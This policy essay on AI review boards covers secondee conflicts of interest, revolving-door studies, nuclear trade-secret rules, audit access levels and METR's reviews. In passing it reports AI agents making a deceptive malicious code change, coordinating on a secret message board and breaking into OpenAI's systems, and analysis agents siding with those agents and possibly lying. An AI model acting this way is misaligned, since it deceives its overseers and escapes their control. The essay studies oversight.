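In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, who used to lead research at OpenAI. Three more joined a year later. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* reports that the reservists can keep their civilian careers and must serve at least 112 hours a year. That minimum is slightly more time than the Cambridge board spent on a single question.

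The members have advised on ammunition supply chains, autonomous vehicles and defenses against drones. At first the rules on conflicts were vague. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that the executives wouldn't step aside from their companies' dealings with the Pentagon, although the Army said they wouldn't make purchasing decisions. It put reserve pay at roughly $10,000 a year. The Next Web put Sankar's reported holdings of Palantir stock and options at over $200 million, so a 1% rise in their value would be worth about 200 years of that pay.

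By June 2026 the Army was describing much stricter rules, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). Members must recuse themselves from anything that affects their financial interests, disclose their finances confidentially and take annual ethics training. Lawyers review each task, and members can't help choose vendors.

The Army recruited Sankar, the technology chief of a major AI contractor, as a reservist. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, told DefenseScoop that Sankar had been very helpful on managing talent but couldn't work on any AI program. An AI board could face the same problem, since the tasks for which it most needs a secondee's expertise will often affect the secondee's employer.

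### Speed, skills and loyalty

Supporters say that borrowing staff is quick, brings in current skills and reaches people who would never apply for a permanent government job. Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, argues that nearly everyone the government wants from industry has unvested stock, and he called making them forfeit it "unworkable" (Kupor 2026, *Pounding the Rock at OPM*). This argument is serious in AI, where the stock may be worth many times a government salary.

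The evidence on recruiting speed is mixed. Tech Force had brought only ten people on board by May, five months after its launch. By mid-November it had about 500, half the original goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The Army says it has cut the time to commission a skilled civilian from more than 18 months to about six (U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026)). Either process would be too slow for a board that needed an expert for next month's release, so the board would have to recruit before it knew which cases it would review.

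Critics worry most about loyalty. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that giving advice on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" there. He also doubted that recusal would be easy, since the recruits might work on AI across the government. Kupor told Fortune (2026) that OPM would use safeguards, such as keeping former company staff away from certain purchasing decisions. That could work for buying software, where an agency can name the bidders, but such limits are harder to apply to AI safety standards, which affect every developer.

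The people who run such a program can have conflicts too. In August, the ethics watchdog CREW (2026) complained to OPM's inspector general that Kupor had held stock in Robinhood, a Tech Force partner. He reported selling shares in the company in June.

The hardest objection to answer is that secondees would see rivals' secrets. A secondee can promise not to repeat what they learn, but they can't help using it after they return to their own company. If they have seen a competitor's method fail, they will steer their team away from it without telling anyone why. The other companies may show the board less for this reason.

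### Patent examiners and their future employers

The best evidence on whether the hope of a future job affects reviewers' decisions comes from the US patent office, where examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many examiners leave after a few years to join law firms that file applications, often for much higher pay. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studies just over a million examiner decisions from 2001 to 2015.

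The patent office assigns applications almost at random within each technical specialty, so examiners can't easily pick strong applications from a firm they favor. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms and how different examiners treated the same firm. Examiners who later became patent practitioners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points.

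An examiner might simply have liked a firm's work and joined it for that reason. Three further results make this less likely to be the whole explanation:

- The same examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, by 5 percentage points in the strictest comparison.
- The favoritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring many examiners.
- Examiners who later left favored firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office didn't.

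The extra patents were also weaker. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that an unspoken understanding would produce the same pattern without a secret deal.

### Securities lawyers who became tougher

Hoping for a job can also make a regulator stricter. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007, and 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms.

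Lawyers who left government for firms that often defend clients against the SEC had won tougher results before they left. Damages were 28% higher when a lawyer's future employer was at the 75th percentile for such work than when it was at the median. Criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive were 7.4% more likely. Defense firms want lawyers who know how to fight these cases, and winning them for the government is a good way to demonstrate that skill.

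Able lawyers may both win more and get better job offers. The results held when deHaan and colleagues adjusted for education and experience. They also found some signs of leniency, for example among lawyers who worked in Washington before moving to specialist firms, though only for some outcomes.

The study covers cases only after the SEC has filed charges, so it would miss a lawyer who quietly dropped a case. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog, made this point in the New York Times article *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC* and said POGO had found former staff contacting current staff long before litigation. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) called the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive.

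Other results are mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research finding that credit rating analysts gave companies that later hired them ratings about a tenth of a standard deviation higher. One of those studies also found that the analysts who left were more accurate overall. Research on bank examiners has generally not found regulatory capture.

The patent and SEC results probably differ because a tough SEC lawyer demonstrates a skill that defense firms will pay for, while a patent examiner who rejects an application mostly annoys the firm that filed it. AI review includes both kinds of work. Testers who break through a model's safeguards resemble the SEC lawyers, because labs want to hire people with that skill. Board members who recommend delaying a release are more like the patent examiners.

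### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period can come before a reviewer starts or after they leave. The SEC study gives little support for a long gap before starting. In a smaller set of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, lawyers who had come from private firms did no better or worse than the others. This is weak evidence about AI review boards, because a law firm isn't the company on trial, and a former lab employee might have to judge a close friend's work. A board could hire former employees at once, provided they have sold their shares, but keep them off their old company's cases for a year or two.

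The patent study gives more reason to restrict where reviewers work afterwards. American officials must already recuse themselves from matters affecting a company while seeking a job there, and those who file public financial disclosures must report job negotiations within three business days, according to a copy of the rules on CustomsMobile. But the patent examiners were generous even to firms that never hired them, so the bias probably starts before any negotiation, too early for recusal to prevent it.

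A ban on joining only the company under review would also miss part of the problem, because reviewers might go easy on the whole industry to protect their chances of a job at any company. A ban on joining any frontier developer would address this, but Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that such limits can discourage talented people from joining an agency. Judging by the SEC results, a ban may also take away a reason to work hard.

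A one-year ban delays the reward of a lab job but removes little of it if the reviewer expects to stay for ten years. It does give the reviewer's knowledge of other companies' secrets time to go out of date. The ban should also cover private advice. Former senior SEC officials can't appear before the agency for clients for a year, but they may still help behind the scenes, as POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* pointed out.

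A board could make a ban fairer by paying people while they wait. If 20 people left the UK institute each year and each received £145,000, the top of its usual salary range, the cost would be £2.9 million, or about 4% of its annual budget. Applying the ban only to people who decide cases would cost even less. Testers could then move freely as long as they reported job talks with a company and stopped working on its models.

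### Tasks for a secondee

Secondees and officials on leave have more to lose than the patent examiners, who only hoped for a job. Their employer can take away the job they already have. The board should therefore give them tasks in which favoring that employer would be hard to do or easy to detect.

| Task | Could a secondee do it? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Teach staff how models behave | Yes | Staff also hear from people at other companies |
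| Build general testing tools | Yes | Permanent staff check the code and choose what to measure |
| Try to break a practice model that the board built | Yes | Staff know which faults they planted |
| Draft safety standards | In part | Several companies and outsiders contribute, and the board publishes who wrote what |
| Test their own company's model | No | |
| Test a competitor's unreleased model | No | |
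| Recommend or vote on a decision | No | |

The condition on testing tools matters because whoever designs a test influences what it misses. A secondee might, without meaning any harm, build a tool that relies on reading a model's reasoning when their own company's models are good at hiding it. Permanent staff could catch this by running the tool on models with known faults.

A fellow with no job to return to could do more, including testing models, once the board had checked the funders and the fellow's plans. A former employee with no remaining stake in their old company could work on everything except its cases. If the board wants to keep a secondee, it could offer them a permanent post on condition that they resign from the company and give up their unvested stock.

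## Can outside reviewers be shown secret material?

An employee on loan from one AI company shouldn't see a rival's unreleased model, but some members of a review board have to. Nuclear regulators routinely read reactor designers' trade secrets, and METR has read unpublished material from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These cases suggest outsiders can usually keep secrets well enough to do the work. The harder problem in AI is that the company under review tends to choose what reviewers see and what they can tell the public.

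### Three kinds of secret

| Kind of secret | Examples | Main victim of a leak | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Training methods, model designs, release dates | The company | A nondisclosure agreement and a redacted public report |
| Dangerous material | Model weights, working cyberattacks, results of biological tests | The public | Testing inside a secure system, with no copies |
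| Classified information | Government tests of weapons knowledge, intelligence about hackers | The country | Security clearance and government premises |

Trade secrets lose their value as competitors catch up, so a board could agree to publish its full reasoning after a year or two. But instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous would still be unsafe to publish then. Reviewers rarely need a copy of a model's weights, because they can test the model while it runs on the company's own computers.

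One document can contain all three kinds of secret. A report on a hacking test might describe how the company trained the model, include a working attack, and mention what an intelligence agency knows about similar attacks. The board would have to separate these parts, because a nondisclosure agreement is too weak for the attack and a security clearance is more than the training method needs.

Companies may also be tempted to call an embarrassing result dangerous. SecureBio limits this risk by checking biological results against a fixed list of hazardous topics or consulting people from universities, civil society and governments. A board could do the same, so that the company isn't the only judge of what is too dangerous to publish.

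### How nuclear licensing handles trade secrets

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can't license a reactor without knowing how it works, but designers don't want competitors to read their fuel data or calculations. Under *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding* (2024), a federal rule better known as 10 CFR 2.390, the NRC's licensing records are public unless an exemption applies. A designer who wants to keep part of a report secret has to request it:

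1. The designer marks the report as proprietary, puts brackets around the secret passages and gives a reason for each, such as "trade secret".
2. A senior employee signs an affidavit, a sworn statement explaining why the information is confidential and how its release would harm the company.
3. The designer prepares a second version without the bracketed text, for the public. GAIN (2021), an Energy Department program that helps nuclear companies, says the NRC often requires this.
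4. NRC staff review the affidavit and the report, then tell the designer whether they accept the request. NRC guidance says the agency keeps protected material in databases with restricted access.

The Commission can disclose even a real trade secret if it decides that the public's need to understand a licensing decision outweighs the harm to the company. If it rejects a request to keep a document secret, the designer can usually withdraw the document, but may then lack the evidence it needs for a license.

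NRC staff read the full version. They can also audit supporting calculations at the company's offices or in its online reading room, which saves the company from filing everything. But if a safety finding depends on a document, the company has to formally submit that document so that later reviewers can check the basis for the finding.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of part-time experts, gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a second opinion. It is probably the closest nuclear equivalent of an AI review board. The committee normally meets in public but can close part of a meeting to discuss proprietary material. It publishes its conclusions in a letter.

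Opponents of a reactor can see trade secrets too. A group that wants to challenge a license can ask for access if it is likely to qualify for a hearing and has a legitimate need for the material. The judges can then issue a protective order, which lets the group's lawyers and experts read the material but use it only for the case. The judges can hold a closed session to discuss it.

Recent reforms have mostly affected other parts of the process. In Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, President Trump directed the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. He also directed it to cut the advisory committee's staff and duties to the legal minimum and have the committee concentrate on novel or noteworthy issues. In March 2026 the NRC revised its freedom-of-information rules, which cover how the public requests records. The marking and affidavit requirements for companies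 are still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, though the Commission can waive the affidavit.

### What an AI board could copy

An AI board could require companies to justify each deletion to somebody who has read the full text. It could also leave brackets in the public version, each labeled with a reason such as "training method" or "biological hazard", so readers could see how much was missing and where. Protective orders are also worth imitating because they let a critic examine the company's evidence, which would especially help lay members.

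The NRC has much more power than an AI evaluator, however. A designer that refuses to hand over a report can't build its reactor, while an AI company can end a voluntary review. A private board also couldn't issue a protective order, so it would have to put similar terms in a contract.

Reactor reviews also last long enough for the two sides to argue about individual passages. A board with 30 days to examine a model would have to agree on the categories of secret beforehand, and name someone to settle disputes within a day or two.

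### Ways to show reviewers AI secrets

In the simplest arrangement, the reviewer signs a nondisclosure agreement and reads documents at the company or on a device the company monitors. This suits material that companies hesitate to send out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that detailed descriptions of safeguards could help attackers, and that outsiders may be unable to repeat some tests exactly, because disclosing the methods would reveal company secrets.

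A company that monitors the device can also see what the reviewer reads and guess what they suspect. Brundage and colleagues say that secure test environments should prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests. The same principle should apply to reading documents. The company could check for copying without seeing the reviewer's searches, for example by having a third party keep the logs.

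Another option is to divide the review team into tiers, so that fewer people know each secret. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists this, along with time limits, as a way to manage auditors' access. METR (2026) already does this, with six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see the model's output, and they refer to it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when talking to someone who knows which company made it.

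On a ten-member review board, three members might read everything while the other seven read a summary. At least two of the three should be specialists who form their opinions separately, because the other seven couldn't check a single specialist's account. Needing two specialists makes the shortage of experts worse, so a board shouldn't limit access this way for material that an ordinary nondisclosure agreement would protect.

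In secure remote testing, the reviewer sends questions to a model that stays on the company's computers. Ordinary remote access protects the weights but may let the company see the test. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer chip, can protect both the weights and the test. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, a nonprofit, but only on small systems outside commercial use.

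An AI summary of material too sensitive to share seems the weakest of the four arrangements. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a related case. The records of the Hugging Face incident were so long that METR's investigators had to rely on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyze them.

One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to side with the agents they were reading about, and an account of one malicious change to Hugging Face's code didn't make clear that the change was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had lied in its analysis.

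A board that receives only a summary cannot even spot-check the original records, as METR could, so it should use the summary mainly to decide which originals to request. If the company refuses to show any of them, the board should treat the summary as the company's own claim.

### The risk that an evaluator loses a secret

Companies have reason to worry about the security of secrets they share with a small organization. METR (2026) described two security incidents from the spring. In one, in March, attackers stole a key from a researcher's poorly protected web application and used about $600,000 worth of credits on public models over three weeks. The researcher had no access to sensitive material.

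In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models systematically searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR accidentally left a flaw in one of those systems that could have exposed unpublished results, including a few from models it classed as sensitive. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it or seen any non-public data.

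METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public systems from its internal ones. These incidents support keeping the most sensitive material at the company, but they don't show that sharing it is unusually risky. Companies lose secrets too, and Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have stolen AI research from at least two frontier companies. If a board reviewed six companies, though, a single break-in could expose secrets from all six. The board should keep each company's material separate and delete whatever it no longer needs.

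### How much access each level of assurance requires

Brundage and colleagues' four levels of audit differ mainly in how much auditors have to take on trust. Each higher level gives auditors everything the lower ones do, and more.

| Level | Access to models | Access to the company | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Remote testing of several versions, with the option to turn off filters, and the models' written reasoning | Written statements, an organization chart and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
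| 2: moderate | Samples of training and testing logs, computing records, and versions with every safeguard removed | Full safety arguments, records of decisions and past incidents, some training data, and interviews with staff | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Full access to the inside of every model, detailed logs and all training data | Authority to examine any system or decision, and ongoing access to internal messages about safety | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
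| 4: very high | Logs that reveal tampering, and inspection of weights and hardware | Several independently chosen teams, with inspections at short notice | Completely new ways to cheat |

For a board that approves releases, level 1 might be enough when a model is clearly less capable than existing ones. For a large training run, the board would need at least level 2, because the danger may depend on unpublished methods and on whether managers follow their own rules. Level 2 auditors can repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one the company uses.

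Level 3 would give outsiders an unusually detailed view of a company, including a continuous record of what its employees say to one another about safety. Employees might then discuss their worries in person to avoid being recorded, which would make the auditors' job harder. An auditor with this much access would also find it difficult to work for a competitor. Brundage and colleagues mention that information could spread between companies that share an auditor.

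They also suggest that if a company withholds material without a good reason, auditors should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do, and that the company should be able to appeal to someone independent. A review board could apply this by declining to approve a project until it sees the missing evidence.

### Recent reviews with unredacted material

METR has criticized a company's arguments despite having access to its secrets. For its review of Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage (a model deliberately working against people's interests), METR (2025) saw both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could compare what the public would read with what Anthropic had removed.

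In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted copy. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but it thought several supporting claims were weak and that Anthropic's tests might have missed bad behavior because the model could tell it was being tested. Two months later, METR was harsher in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), where it said the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

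METR had more editorial independence in a larger project, though the companies involved kept some control over what it published. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started running small operations without permission, but could not have made those operations very hard to shut down.

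The companies couldn't veto the final report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But each could leave the project without the public finding out, until it approved the use of its information. Each could also remove non-public details, and METR mentioned only the deletions it considered very important to its conclusions.

METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It seldom objected to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims it thought were neither solid nor particularly relevant. This admission makes its report more credible, but readers can't judge the omissions. A board that publishes its reasons should record every deletion, including those it considers unimportant.

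### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation shows that it matters a great deal who selects the evidence. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August 2026. With AI help, they read about 1,300 unredacted records of what individual AI agents had done and thought. They also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI first invited the team for two days and gave it about 285 records. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited it back twice and eventually supplied nearly 1,200 records, some of which overlapped with the first set. If the investigation had ended as planned, the public report would have relied on less than a quarter of the evidence. OpenAI deserves credit for providing more records, but it could have refused.

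The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems, so they needed a way to check whether their records were complete. They randomly sampled 100 messages that the agents had posted on a secret message board and looked for the record of the agent that had written each one. The results suggested that the agents in their records had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. A review board could use similar checks whenever a company chooses which documents to provide.

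Such a check can cover only what the investigation covers. OpenAI chose the dates to be investigated, which excluded the agents' earlier use of message boards during training and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to prevent another incident. They couldn't test the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it.

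OpenAI also limited what the team could publish. The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

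The investigation combined two levels on Brundage and colleagues' scale. The team saw incident records and interviewed staff, as level 2 auditors would, but it had little time and a narrow remit. METR has said a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

### What security clearance costs

A review that depends on classified information needs members with security clearances. Including them can be worthwhile because AI companies may lack the information to test for some dangers themselves. The Frontier Model Forum says outside testers can be especially helpful in classified areas.

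In the United States, a top-secret clearance usually takes months, while the government's framework for testing new models allows up to 30 days. Board members would therefore have to be cleared long before the board knew which model they would review.

Nationality is a bigger obstacle, because US security clearance is normally open only to citizens. Export controls can also stop foreign nationals from seeing some unclassified material, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Suppose each of the six specialists in the earlier example also had only a 50% chance of getting clearance, regardless of their ties. The chance that any one of them was eligible would fall from 60% to 30%, and the board's chance of finding at least three who were eligible would fall from 82% to about 26%.

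A security clearance also restricts what its holder can publish. Holders sign a lifelong agreement not to reveal classified information, and they often have to submit related writing for government review before publishing it. An academic may turn down a seat on the board for this reason. A member who disagrees with a classified decision may be unable to explain why in public, or even to the board's uncleared members.

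A small group of members with security clearances could handle the classified evidence separately. The rest of the board would ask them specific questions, such as whether the classified tests make a model look more or less dangerous than the company's own tests do. The group would answer in an unclassified note and record any disagreement. The full board could then decide and publish most of its reasons.

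### The secret American testing framework

The US government went further in 2026 and kept the testing rules themselves secret. On 4 August it showed a draft of its testing framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish it, so only companies that might take part would know the details.

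It wasn't clear whether the rules were kept secret for national security or to avoid outside comments. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The companies under review also had a chance to influence the rules, while independent experts couldn't examine them.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a company that knows the exact tests could train its model to pass them. De Mooy accepts this but argues that the government could publish much more. The American government has long published which encryption strengths and computer speeds its export rules cover, while keeping its methods of assessing products classified. An AI framework could likewise list the abilities that trigger a review without revealing the tests.

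De Mooy also wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, plus prompt notice whenever it restricts a model. This information wouldn't help an attacker, but it would let the public see whether the government treats companies consistently, which is especially important when it is in a dispute with one of them. About 100 organizations had early access to restricted models in August, and De Mooy notes that the government hadn't published its criteria for choosing them.

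### The dismissals at OpenAI

An access agreement sets out what reviewers must keep secret, but company employees also need to know what they can tell the reviewers. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that involved this question. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed them over the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

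OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not say what information was involved.

The three researchers OpenAI fired deny wrongdoing. Korbak said OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him but gave no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' open letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired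 all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Korbak may have had permission to talk to METR but exceeded it, or OpenAI may have punished him for ordinary cooperation. OpenAI may also have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the same information. There is even less public information about what Wang allegedly did.

Whether or not the firings were justified, they could discourage other employees from helping reviewers. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak in ways that used to be normal at OpenAI. METR relied on conversations with OpenAI staff in its investigation and praised many of them for being forthcoming. If such people now answer only the narrowest questions, reviewers could get every document they ask for and still not learn which ones matter.

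Before a review begins, a company should give its staff and the reviewers a written list of subjects that staff can discuss. A named person should decide doubtful cases quickly. If managers later want to punish someone for talking to a reviewer, someone outside management should examine the evidence first. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee, which was one of the recipients of the researchers' letter, could do this.

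These rules would still let a company dismiss someone who leaked its secrets. Nuclear employees have stronger protection, because NRC rules forbid license holders from punishing them for giving the agency information about safety violations. METR is not a regulator, so it would have to negotiate similar protection for a company's employees before questioning them.
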